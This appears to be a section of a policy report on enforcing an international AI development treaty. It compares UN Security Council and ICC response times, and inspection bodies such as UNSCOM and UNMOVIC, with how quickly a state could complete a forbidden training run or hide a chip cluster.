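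Getting the permanent members to agree would be much harder than drafting the text. They accepted automatic sanctions against Iran in 2015, but under Resolution 2231 the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state. An AI agreement would have to cover China and the United States. If one of them broke it, that country could not veto the sanctions, while its rival could veto any attempt to lift them. Each would be giving up more than the Soviet Union refused to give up in 1946, and might agree only if the penalties were mild or if it received an exemption that defeated much of the agreement's purpose.

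The parties could instead put the default in the treaty, without involving the Council. Countries that make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, could promise to halt exports to a violator automatically unless the governing body voted to let them continue. No permanent member could veto the halt, but each supplier's government would still have to stop its own companies from selling. A government that rejected the agency's finding could let sales continue, much as Russia and China treat the sanctions on Iran as if they did not exist.

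## How long referral takes compared with the speed of AI development

The Security Council first imposed nuclear sanctions on Iran 1,592 days after an exile group exposed the country's secret facilities. A government with 10,000 AI chips of a type on sale since 2022 would need about three days to complete a training run that one draft treaty forbids. The two figures measure different things, but an AI agency would need to know how much it could shorten the time before sanctions and lengthen the time a forbidden run takes.

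### The record in days

The table counts from the day the IAEA's Board found a breach. It leaves out Romania and Libya, whose cases needed no urgent action.

| State and date of finding | Finding to report | Report to first Council resolution | Report to new sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 18 July 1991 | 0 | 28 | Already under embargo |
| North Korea, 1 April 1993 | 0 | 40 | None followed |
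| North Korea, 12 February 2003 | 0 | 1,249 | 1,340 |
| Iran, 24 September 2005 | 133 | 177 | 322 |
| Syria, 9 June 2011 | 0 | None | None |
| Iran, 12 June 2025 | 454 | None in the first 87 days | None; older sanctions were already back |

The Security Council responded to North Korea in 40 days in 1993, but Resolution 825 only called on the government to change course. In Iran's first case, the Council took 53 days to issue a non-binding statement and 177 to make a binding demand. In the second, it took 48 days to hold a meeting. The Board took 454 days to report Iran the second time, almost as long as the 455 days the first case took to go from the Board's finding to the Council's sanctions.

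Most of the time passed before the Board made any finding. The Iranian exile group held its press conference on 14 August 2002, 1,137 days before the Board's first finding on Iran, and former officials told the Congressional Research Service that the United States had already known of some of the activities. The Board's second finding on Iran concerned failures that began in 2019, at least 1,990 days earlier. Its finding on Syria came 1,372 days after the bombing of the suspected reactor. The Board was quicker with North Korea, making its 1993 finding less than a year after inspections began.

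Iran's first case took 1,592 days. It would have been 322 days shorter if the Council had acted on the day of the Board's report, and another 133 days shorter if the Board had reported at once. The remaining 1,137 days were not all wasted, since inspectors were collecting evidence and Iran had suspended much of its enrichment work for part of the period. But an AI treaty that speeds up only reporting and Council action would not shorten this earlier and longer stage.

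The Council can move fast when nobody doubts the facts. It imposed sanctions five days after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and adopted its resolution on Syria's chemical weapons 37 days after the Ghouta attack. But removing the veto does not guarantee speed. The OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, took 286 days after their July 2020 ultimatum to suspend Syria's voting rights.

### Breakout time for a bomb

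In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, starting from the material and centrifuges it already has. It excludes building the weapon itself, which could take months more. Negotiators use breakout time to set limits. If inspectors can detect a breakout attempt in weeks and governments need months to respond, the permitted stockpile must be small enough that breakout would take longer than detection and response combined.

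American negotiators of the 2015 deal aimed for a breakout time of at least a year, up from two or three months. Sanctions at the pace of 2005–06 would have taken three months longer than a year, but the deal's 30-day snapback procedure fitted within it. By 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. Iran had already done most of the enrichment work by then. On the eve of the 2025 war, its stock was enough for ten weapons if enriched further, by an IAEA yardstick that Murphy cites.

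### Breakout time for a training run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses "breakout" to mean an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Nobody knows how long that would take. The time needed to finish a forbidden training run is easier to calculate, because the paper's draft treaty bans any run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations.

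Run time = compute limit ÷ (number of chips × effective speed of each chip)

Nvidia's H100 chip, the draft's unit of measurement, can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Training runs lose time moving data, so a reasonable estimate of the effective speed is about 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, a thousand chips perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

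| H100s | Limit of 10^23 | Limit of 10^24 | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 181 days | 5 years | 50 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

A violator would need longer than the shortest times in the table, because a small job does not divide efficiently among 100,000 chips. The table also leaves out the weeks or months of preparing data and testing code, though a government could do some of that work without breaking the limit.

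Faster chips shorten every time in the table proportionally. Nvidia's B200, the generation after the H100, is about 2.3 times as fast at the same precision, so 1,000 B200s would need 13 days instead of 29. Lower precision also shortens the times. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, and estimate two years for 16 H100s, compared with five in the table.

The same formula can be rearranged to give the number of chips a treaty could lose track of and still allow a response before a run finished. Iran's first case took 455 days to go from finding to sanctions. A run of 10^24 operations would last that long only if the violator had no more than about 64 H100s. If the response took 40 days, the limit would be about 720.

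Crossing the limit would not in itself be a catastrophe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and the drafters set the limit low to leave a margin. That margin shrinks as training methods improve. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the 1,000 chips that once needed 29 days to train a model could match it in about one day after three years. To preserve the margin, a treaty would need to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on better methods, as the draft does.

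### Stolen weights and forbidden capabilities

Breakout time is close to zero for copied weights. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each fills a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second and about five minutes at 25. No referral could stop the copying, so the useful trigger would be weak security where the weights are held, before anyone takes them. After a theft, the Council could still affect the thief's supply of chips for running the model or training it further.

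Capability is the most important endpoint and the hardest to put a date on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development together, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Detection and response together must take less time than that. A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within ten months would be adequate at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

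In Gan's main example, if one country cheats on the pause, the other immediately resumes its own development. Gan calculates that the pause remains worth keeping for 18.9 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either side gains. A 40-day wait before the response would shorten this to roughly 14 months. If the response were Council sanctions 455 days after a finding, it would come too late to deter cheating even on the first day of the pause.

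These numbers are illustrative and rest on assumed payoffs and a scenario in which the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. In the same model, a follower that overtakes during a three-year pause still loses the race after the leader restarts on schedule. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating at the outset, though a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

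### METR's trend as a guide

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the models can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this "time horizon" doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate, it would double just over four times, an eighteenfold increase, in the 454 days between the Board's second finding on Iran and its report. An agency's technical assessment of a model could be badly out of date by the time the Council read it.

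However, the trend is a poor measure of breakout. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Eighteenfold growth therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A treaty that banned models above, say, a 100-hour horizon would lead to disputes about whether a model had exceeded the limit.

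The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trend describes companies that are free to buy chips, hire researchers and publish. A violator working in secret under a treaty would have fewer of these advantages and might progress much more slowly.

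### Closing the gap

Earlier triggers for referral would save the most time. If the breach is a completed run, inspectors have to reconstruct what the chips computed after the run is over. If the breach is possessing an undeclared cluster, they only need to find the hardware, possibly before anyone switches it on. Scher and colleagues' draft treats both as breaches, and requires governments to report runs above 10^22 operations before they start. A trigger based on unresolved suspicion, like the one in paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model agreement, would save time in the same way but produce more false alarms.

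The agency could also act while the Council deliberated. Under the draft, its technical staff could order a pause in a monitored run that showed worrying capabilities, require chips to stay off when inspectors could not verify their use, and tighten the compute limits for 30 days without prior approval. Such orders could take effect in hours, fast enough to interrupt a three-day run, but only if the government obeys or the hardware lets outsiders disable the chips. Scher and colleagues expect controls that can withstand a state's tampering to take another two to five years to develop.

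Limits on unmonitored chips directly lengthen the time a breakout would take. The draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s because a cluster of that size is too slow to matter alone, as the last part of the table's 16-chip row shows. But 63 such clusters working together would finish a training run of 10^24 operations in about 29 days if the connections between them caused no delay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites. The draft counts networked machines as one cluster, so the monitoring requirement would cover them, but inspectors would still have to discover the network. The draft also allows a cap on annual chip production. In Gan's model, response time shrinks because computing power grows, so a cap would slow the decline.

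### The case that large clusters are slow and visible

The calculation so far assumes that the violator already has installed and powered chips. A violator without them would first have to build a large data centre, which takes much longer than using one. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12 months to build, and that the fastest frontier facility completed so far took about four. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and power use on that scale leaves traces in the grid and in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth that size.

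This is a good argument against the most alarming comparisons, and it gets stronger as the dangerous amount of computation rises. A run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 H100s most of a year, so a government that wanted to finish sooner would need a site that is hard to hide. But construction time alone would not give the Council long enough to act at its 2005–06 pace. If the Board had found a breach on the day construction began, a four-month project would still have finished 335 days before sanctions, and a twelve-month project 90 days before.

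The argument is weaker for smaller runs. A thousand H100s draw about 1.3 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could find a cluster of that size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that around a million AI chips worldwide are unaccounted for, and describes a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult but impossible to rule out. Chips also do about 1.6 times more work per watt with each passing year, so in three years a cluster could match the 130-megawatt one using only about 32 megawatts.

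A government could expel the inspectors from a data centre that it built and declared legally and start a forbidden run the same day, with no construction to give warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend breakout time to a decade or more, but they chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI.

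## Links that run both ways under the Rome Statute

An AI agency would lose less time to a divided Security Council if it could keep working without the Council's permission. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can usually work without it. The Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression under the Rome Statute, a treaty that took effect in July 2002. The Council can send cases to the Court and suspend them, and the Court can report uncooperative states to the Council. Of the Council's five permanent members, France and the United Kingdom have joined the Court, but China, Russia and the United States have not.

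### Referral, deferral and reports of non-cooperation

The International Criminal Court can normally act only if the crime took place in a country that has accepted its jurisdiction, or if the suspect is a citizen of one. Under Article 13(b) of the *Rome Statute*, neither condition applies when the Security Council, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, refers a "situation", meaning a whole conflict or crisis, to the Court's prosecutor. The Council can therefore expose officials to prosecution even if their state never joined the Court. The prosecutor and judges decide whom to charge.

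Under Article 16, the Court may not begin or continue an investigation or prosecution for 12 months after the Council asks it to hold off in a Chapter VII resolution, and the Council may renew the request. A 1994 draft by the UN's International Law Commission instead required the Council's agreement before any prosecution could begin in a situation the Council was handling under Chapter VII, so a single permanent member could have kept the Court out with a veto. Singapore proposed the reversal that became Article 16. A permanent member that wants to protect an ally now needs nine votes and no veto from the other four permanent members. The 2015 resolution on Iran reversed the default for sanctions in a similar way.

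Under Article 87(7), the judges may find that a member state has failed to cooperate, for instance by not arresting a suspect. They may then refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, which is made up of the Court's member states, or to the Council if the case came from the Council. Article 87(5) has a similar rule for non-member states that agreed to cooperate and then did not.

The UN and the Court signed a relationship agreement on 4 October 2004, and it took effect the same day, according to the UN Treaty Series (2004). Much of it matches the arms control agencies' agreements. But Article 17 of the ICC's *Negotiated Relationship Agreement between the International Criminal Court and the United Nations* requires the Secretary-General to pass on a referral or deferral "immediately". It also requires the Council to tell the Court what "action, if any" it has taken on a finding of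 non-cooperation, wording that does not commit the Council to act.

| Link | What the Council has to do | If one permanent member votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Referral (Art. 13(b)) | Adopt a Chapter VII resolution | The Court gets no case from the Council |
| Deferral (Art. 16) | Adopt a Chapter VII resolution | The case continues |
| Non-cooperation (Art. 87) | Report any action it takes | The finding stands, without a Council penalty |

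### Six months' wait for aggression

The Council has the Charter power to determine that a state has committed aggression, and its permanent members did not want the Court to make that determination first. Amendments to the Statute in 2010 settled on a waiting period. A prosecutor who sees grounds to investigate aggression by a member state must notify the UN Secretary-General and check whether the Council has made a determination. If it has, the investigation can go ahead. If the Council makes no determination within six months, the prosecutor can still proceed with the approval of the Court's pre-trial judges, unless the Council has used Article 16.

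The amendments also leave a much larger gap. Member states can opt out of the Court's jurisdiction over aggression, and unless the Council refers the case, the Court has no jurisdiction over aggression by an outside state's nationals or on its territory. Russia's invasion of Ukraine falls into this gap because Russia is not a member and could veto a referral. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to set up a separate tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine.

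### How the Council has voted

| Date | Draft | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | Deferral for peacekeepers | 15–0–0 | Adopted (Resolution 1422) |
| June 2003 | Renewal of that deferral | 12–0–3 | Adopted (Resolution 1487) |
| March 2005 | Referral of Darfur | 11–0–4 | Adopted (Resolution 1593) |
| February 2011 | Referral of Libya | 15–0–0 | Adopted (Resolution 1970) |
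| November 2013 | Deferral of two Kenyan cases | 7–0–8 | Failed, two votes short |
| May 2014 | Referral of Syria | 13–2–0 | Vetoed by China and Russia |

Darfur, a region of Sudan, was the Council's first referral. A UN commission of inquiry had recommended it two months earlier. The United States opposed the Court but set conditions for abstaining. Algeria, Brazil and China also abstained. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *5158th meeting* (2005), the American delegate said her government had asked for a provision exempting people from other non-member states who were serving in Sudan. She was also pleased that the UN would pay none of the costs, and warned that the United States could withhold funding if this changed. Algeria's delegate called the result "two-track justice".

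The Council referred Libya to the Court only 11 days after the start of the period the referral covers. The vote was unanimous, although five Council members had not joined the Court. The resolution (UN, 2011) contains the same two concessions. Citizens of non-member states other than Libya can be tried only in their own countries' courts for acts in operations that the Council authorised, and the Court's members and voluntary donors pay all the costs. Libya "shall cooperate fully", but the Council only urges other states to do so. Brazil voted in favour but objected strongly to the exemption for non-members' citizens.

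The French draft on Syria received 13 votes (UN, 2014), but even this draft included a concession. UN diplomats told The Moscow Times (2014) that the United States agreed to support it only after making sure the Court could not prosecute Israelis over the occupation of the Golan Heights.

The two situations the Council has referred, Darfur and Libya, therefore both involved governments that no permanent member cared enough to protect. This does not make either referral unjustified, since the crimes in both places were grave. But a suspect's chance of facing the Court through a Council referral depends heavily on whether his government has allies among the permanent members.

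### Deferrals for peacekeepers and for Kenya

Article 16 has also served powerful states, though less reliably. In 2002 the United States blocked the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia because it feared political prosecutions of its peacekeepers. It relented after the Council asked the Court to hold off for a year on any cases against peacekeepers from states that had not joined the Court, although no such cases existed. The UN's report on the vote (UN 2002) also describes a letter in which Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa denied that the Council could change the meaning of a treaty.

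When the Council renewed the exemption in June 2003, Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that Article 16 was meant for particular situations, not for such a sweeping request. According to the UN, Jordan's delegate argued that the Council had reversed the default order in which it and the Court dealt with a case. France, Germany and Syria abstained. A year later the United States stopped seeking another renewal. UN News' *US drops measure on immunity for troops in UN peace operations* quotes its delegate as saying this was "to avoid a prolonged and divisive debate". PBS NewsHour's *U.S. Drops International Criminal Court Exemption Bid* (2004) reported that allegations of American abuse of prisoners in Iraq and Afghanistan had made the exemption hard to defend.

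The vote on Kenya is a better test of the rule. The Court had charged President Uhuru Kenyatta and his deputy, William Ruto, over the violence that killed more than 1,100 people after the 2007 election. African governments wanted a year's delay. China and Russia voted for it, but the other three permanent members and five elected members abstained, according to the UN Security Council record. The draft therefore failed without a veto, as UN News' *Security Council* explains. Under the 1994 draft of the treaty, Kenyatta's supporters might have needed only a veto from one sympathetic permanent member. Rwanda's delegate complained afterwards that Article 16 seemed to have been "conceived by big powers to protect themselves", according to Nation's *Uhuru Kenyatta's bid to stop ICC trials fails at the UN*.

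The rule kept the Council from stopping the cases, but both later failed. The prosecutor dropped the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014 for lack of evidence, and the judges ended Ruto's trial in 2016.

### Findings that the Council left unanswered

The Court issued arrest warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009 and 2010. He kept travelling, including to member states that had a duty to arrest him, and the judges reported several of those states to the Council. According to the UN, the prosecutor told the Council in December 2018 that al-Bashir was still travelling "with no response from the Council".

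By July 2017 the Court's judges had begun to doubt that reporting non-cooperation to the Security Council was worthwhile. That month they found that South Africa should have arrested Bashir when he visited two years earlier, but they did not refer the matter to the Council, partly because it had not taken measures against anyone after past referrals. The Council's inaction does not always discourage reporting, since the IAEA's Board kept reporting Iran while the Council was deadlocked.

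Italy may have benefited from the same doubts. On 19 January 2025 its police arrested Osama Elmasry Njeem, who allegedly ran a prison in Tripoli where guards tortured and killed detainees. Two days later an appeal court in Rome ordered his release on procedural grounds, and the government expelled him to Libya. In October the judges found that Italy had failed to comply but put off deciding whether to refer it to the Assembly or the Council, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on non-cooperation* (2025). The judges referred Hungary, which did not arrest Israel's prime minister that April, to the Assembly because the Council had not referred the Palestinian case to the Court. The same report still asks members to make sure that the Council addresses what the Court sends it.

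### Darfur and Libya in 2026

More than twenty-one years after the referral, the Court has convicted one person for crimes in Darfur, the militia leader Ali Kushayb, who is appealing against his conviction and 20-year sentence. Sudan has still not handed over Bashir or two other suspects. Dabanga's *ICC Deputy Prosecutor* reports that in July 2026 the Court's deputy prosecutor praised the government for helping her investigators find witnesses to crimes in the current war. The Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the government, had not answered her requests. This suggests that governments cooperate more readily when the evidence concerns their enemies.

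The Court has also been short of money. According to allAfrica's *Sudan*, the prosecutor's July 2025 report listed a lack of resources, restricted access to Darfur and slow replies from states among the obstacles to the work. Dabanga's *Sudanese lawyers slam ICC prosecutor's report* quotes critics who called the Court's record a "chronic failure". The Council bears some of the blame, because it referred the war to the Court without providing a budget for the investigation.

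The acting prosecutor, Mame Mandiaye Niang, told the Council on 18 November 2026 that his office was making progress on Libya despite pressure, according to Alwihda Info's *Libye : la CPI avance vers la justice malgré les obstacles* (2026). The trial of Khaled El Hishri, whom Germany arrested in 2025, had yet to start. Kossaify (2026) refers to the delay in the headline *15 years later, International Criminal Court is to open trial over torture*.

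The referrals are slow, but they have outlasted the agreement that produced them. In 2023 the prosecutor opened an investigation into the new war in Darfur under the 2005 resolution, without asking a divided Council for another vote. How far an old referral can cover later crimes is in dispute. On 2 November 2026 three judges unanimously upheld jurisdiction over Njeem, whose alleged crimes began in 2015, four years after the Libyan referral. Two of them held that Resolution 1970 still covered his conduct, while the third relied on a declaration in which Libya accepted the Court's jurisdiction, according to the ICC (2026). Maia (2026), in *ICC*, points out that the question also concerns Sudan. If judges read the 2005 referral narrowly, the Court might need a similar declaration from Sudan to deal with recent crimes.

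### What an AI agency could borrow

An AI treaty could include a clause like Article 13(b) of the Rome Statute, authorising the agency to inspect a state outside the treaty when the Security Council orders it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The state's duty to admit inspectors would come from the Charter. The treaty would supply inspectors who already knew their powers, as the IAEA's inspectors did in Iraq. The clause would most likely be used against a small country that hosts large data centres and stays out of the treaty to attract them. China and the United States could veto an inspection of themselves or of anyone they wanted to protect.

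The exemptions would do more damage in an AI case than they did in Darfur. Foreign companies often own or run the computers in such a country, so a clause excluding outsiders could exempt the operator that inspectors had come to check. The order should cover everyone at a site. It should also oblige the governments of chip suppliers and cloud companies to help, whereas in Darfur the Council only urged other states to help the Court. Finally, it should describe the activity it covers and have no end date, so that a new building or owner does not require another vote.

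Members of the AI agency's treaty should assume that the UN will not pay for cases the Security Council refers. The Rome Statute allows the UN to fund such cases if the General Assembly approves, but the Council ruled this out in both of its referrals to the International Criminal Court. A reserve fund, collected in advance, would let an AI agency start work on a referral immediately.

A version of Article 16 would suit an AI agency well, with a few changes. To pause a case against an American laboratory, the United States would need nine Council votes and no Chinese veto, and China would likewise need to avoid an American veto for a case against a Chinese one. But Article 16's 12-month pause is far too long when a thousand chips can finish a forbidden training run in 29 days. A pause of perhaps 30 days, for one named case, could suspend penalties and leave the inspectors in place. The Bosnian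 episode shows that a permanent member can still get a broader pause by holding up something else the Council needs. Limits in the treaty would give other governments a legal objection, but they had a good one in 2002 and it did not stop the Council. The Council could also override the limits with a binding decision.

This protection covers only what the agency and its members can do themselves, such as making findings or suspending a violator's rights. It does not help sanctions pass the Council.

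The aggression rule offers a remedy for reports the Council leaves unanswered. An AI treaty could give the Council a fixed time to respond, after which the treaty's members would take their own measures. That period would have to be days or weeks, and the treaty should not copy the aggression rule's exclusion of states that have not joined. The treaty would also need severe penalties, which the Court's Assembly lacks.

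Article 18 of the UN-ICC agreement is worth copying. It lets the UN give the prosecutor documents in confidence, on the condition that they are used only to generate new evidence. Governments might share intelligence about a hidden data centre on those terms, since inspectors could use it to decide where to look without ever having to publish it.

### People travel and data centres do not

The comparison fails in one important way, because the Court tries individuals, while an AI agency would verify what states and companies are doing. Any member state can arrest a suspect who leaves the country that protects him, as El Hishri did. Inspectors have to enter a particular building, usually with help from the government that controls it. The closest equivalent to an arrest abroad would be other countries cutting off the building's supply of chips.

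A warrant from the Court can remain useful for years, and Kushayb's conviction was still valuable twenty years after the referral. An AI inspection may be of little use if it happens after a model has finished training or someone has copied its weights. The Court can also sentence people to prison itself when it convicts them in its custody, whereas an AI agency would usually depend on governments to act on its findings.

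Under Article 17 of the Statute, the Court must stand aside if a state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting the case itself. This rule would suit an AI agency only in some cases. A government that ran a forbidden project could not be trusted to investigate it. But if a company had deceived its government, the agency could reasonably let that government shut the project down first, provided that inspectors were there to check.

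## Verification bodies created by the Council itself

A treaty-based agency that finds a breach still has to persuade the Security Council to act. The Council can also create the inspectorate itself, as it did for Iraq in 1991 and 1999. Article 29 of the UN Charter lets it set up the subsidiary bodies it needs. If it does so under Chapter VII, every UN member has to cooperate as soon as the Council votes, without ratifying anything. The state facing inspection cannot refuse unless it holds a veto.

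A government that never wanted inspectors has little reason to help them. A verification body created by the Council may also need further Council votes to keep operating, and a permanent member that once supported it may have changed its mind by then.

### UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991 to 1998

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the cease-fire. Twelve members voted for it on 3 April, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) would carry out inspections and supervise the destruction of these weapons, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq consented to these terms, as it had to before the cease-fire could take effect, but it was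 a defeated country under embargo when it did so.

UNSCOM began inspecting in June, about two months after the vote. No international inspection system then existed for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by the staff of UNSCOM's successor. The inspectors had to work out most of their methods on the job. But they could enter any site without notice, whether or not Iraq had declared it, and could copy records, interview people, take aerial photographs and send samples abroad. OPCW challenge inspections, by contrast, give the state some notice and a say in what inspectors see.

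Iraq obstructed the inspectors anyway. In September 1991 Iraqis held an IAEA team in a car park for four days. In March 1992 the government admitted that it had failed to declare 92 missiles and more than 24,000 chemical munitions, which it had secretly destroyed. It revealed the scope of its biological weapons programme only after Hussein Kamel, the head of its military industries, defected in August 1995.

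UNSCOM nevertheless achieved a great deal. By March 1998, according to its own tally, it had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent, and Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory (UNSCOM, 1998).

UNSCOM's funding was a constant worry. UN members did not all support a proposal to share the cost, so the Council charged it to Iraq. But Iraq refused until 1996 to sell oil on the UN's terms, and UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations. In October 1996 its chairman warned that it might have to start closing down in January. A share of Iraqi oil revenue, later set at 0.8 per cent, kept it open. Governments also lent UNSCOM most of its experts and usually paid their salaries. In 1998 they supplied more than 40 of its about 60 headquarters staff.

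This dependence on a few governments helped destroy UNSCOM. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that the information had helped it choose bombing targets. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* (1999), the Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment to intercept the services' coded radio traffic. It gave UNSCOM the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that his staff were spies. In March, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (1999), the Washington Post described a separate eavesdropping operation that was unrelated to disarmament and conducted without UNSCOM's knowledge.

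By then the inspections had ended. Iraq had stopped them in August 1998 and the monitoring in October. It promised in November to cooperate again, but on 15 December Butler told the Council that it had not kept the promise. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States and the United Kingdom had expected a negative report and had ordered an attack two days earlier. Bombing began on 16 December, after the inspectors had left. The timing made Butler's report look like a pretext for the attack, although the report may well have been accurate.

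### UNMOVIC and the approach to war

The Council needed a year to agree on a replacement. On 17 December 1999 it created the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. UNMOVIC hired its inspectors as UN staff and bought most of its own equipment. It accepted intelligence from governments but gave none in return. At least two laboratories were to test each sample, and Iraq was to receive a portion of it.

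These rules made UNMOVIC less dependent on individual governments, but the Council kept close control of it. Under the resolution, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* (1999), the Council had to approve the chairman and the work programme. In January 2000 China, France and Russia rejected the Secretary-General's first choice for chairman, Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, and accepted Hans Blix instead.

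The resolution also contained an early form of snapback. If Iraq cooperated for 120 days, the Council intended to suspend most civilian sanctions. The sanctions would return on the fifth working day after Blix or the IAEA's Director General reported a lack of cooperation, unless the Council decided otherwise. An AI agreement could copy this trigger, which relied on a report from the head of an inspection body, rather than the 2015 one for Iran, which needed only one government to believe that Iran was breaking the deal. The Council never suspended the sanctions, so the rule was never tested.

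Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. It let the inspectors in during November 2002, after the Council adopted Resolution 1441 and while Iraq was under threat of invasion. By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had more than 200 people in the country.

In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) told the Council on 7 March that his teams had met far fewer difficulties than UNSCOM had, perhaps because of the outside pressure. They had found no evidence of the mobile weapons laboratories or underground plants that intelligence agencies had described, but had found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the permitted range. Iraq had already destroyed 34 of them. Blix thought that resolving the remaining questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

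The inspectors left on 18 March and the war began the next day. An American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The Council had created a competent inspectorate but could not make the United States and the United Kingdom, both permanent members, wait for the results.

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* treats unity among the permanent members as a precondition for effective inspections. Its staff also doubted that inspectors would get such wide powers again, since those powers came from a military defeat. They credited monitoring with stopping Iraq's forbidden missile work, which resumed only while inspectors were absent between 1999 and 2002. They were judging their own work, but the later weapons search in Iraq supports much of what they claimed.

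Iraq destroyed many weapons in 1991 without witnesses or adequate records, so it could never prove that they were gone. A government that says it has deleted a forbidden AI model would be in the same position, because a copy could survive on a few drives. An order to delete a model would therefore need to let inspectors watch the deletion, and even then they could not rule out a copy made earlier.

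### The Joint Investigative Mechanism in Syria

For Syria, the Council combined its own authority with a treaty agency's expertise. OPCW investigators could establish whether chemical weapons had been used there, but had no mandate to say who had used them. *Resolution 2235 (2015)* created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible, for one year with the possibility of extension. Its right to visit places and question people rested on the duty to cooperate in Resolution 2118. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, describes the power to assign responsibility as unique among past UN and OPCW chemical weapons investigations.

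A table by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI lists six attacks that the investigators attributed, four to the Syrian government and two to the non-state group ISIL. Russia had supported creating the mechanism in 2015, and the Council renewed it for another year in November 2016.

On 24 October 2017, Russia vetoed the next renewal of the investigators' mandate, two days before they released their findings on the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that Russia left open whether the findings might change its mind. The investigators blamed the Syrian government. Russia then vetoed an American draft on 16 November and a Japanese draft for a 30-day extension on 17 November, when the mandate ran out. Russia could object to the findings at any time, but because the mandate had an end date, it could also end the investigation by vetoing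 renewal.

OPCW members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to move the work of assigning blame for chemical attacks to their own secretariat, according to DW's *OPCW can now assign blame for chemical attacks* (2018). The secretariat's investigators took up attacks on which the mechanism had reached no conclusion. The OPCW (2026) issued their fifth report in January 2026, more than eight years after the mechanism closed.

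### Resolution 1540

The Council has also made rules for every state without creating inspectors. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously under Chapter VII in April 2004, was meant to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and smugglers. It requires all states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain such weapons, account for and secure sensitive materials, police their borders and control exports. A treaty with the same content would have taken years to negotiate and would have bound only the states that joined. Pakistan, then on the Council, objected to fifteen governments legislating for all the others, but voted in favour.

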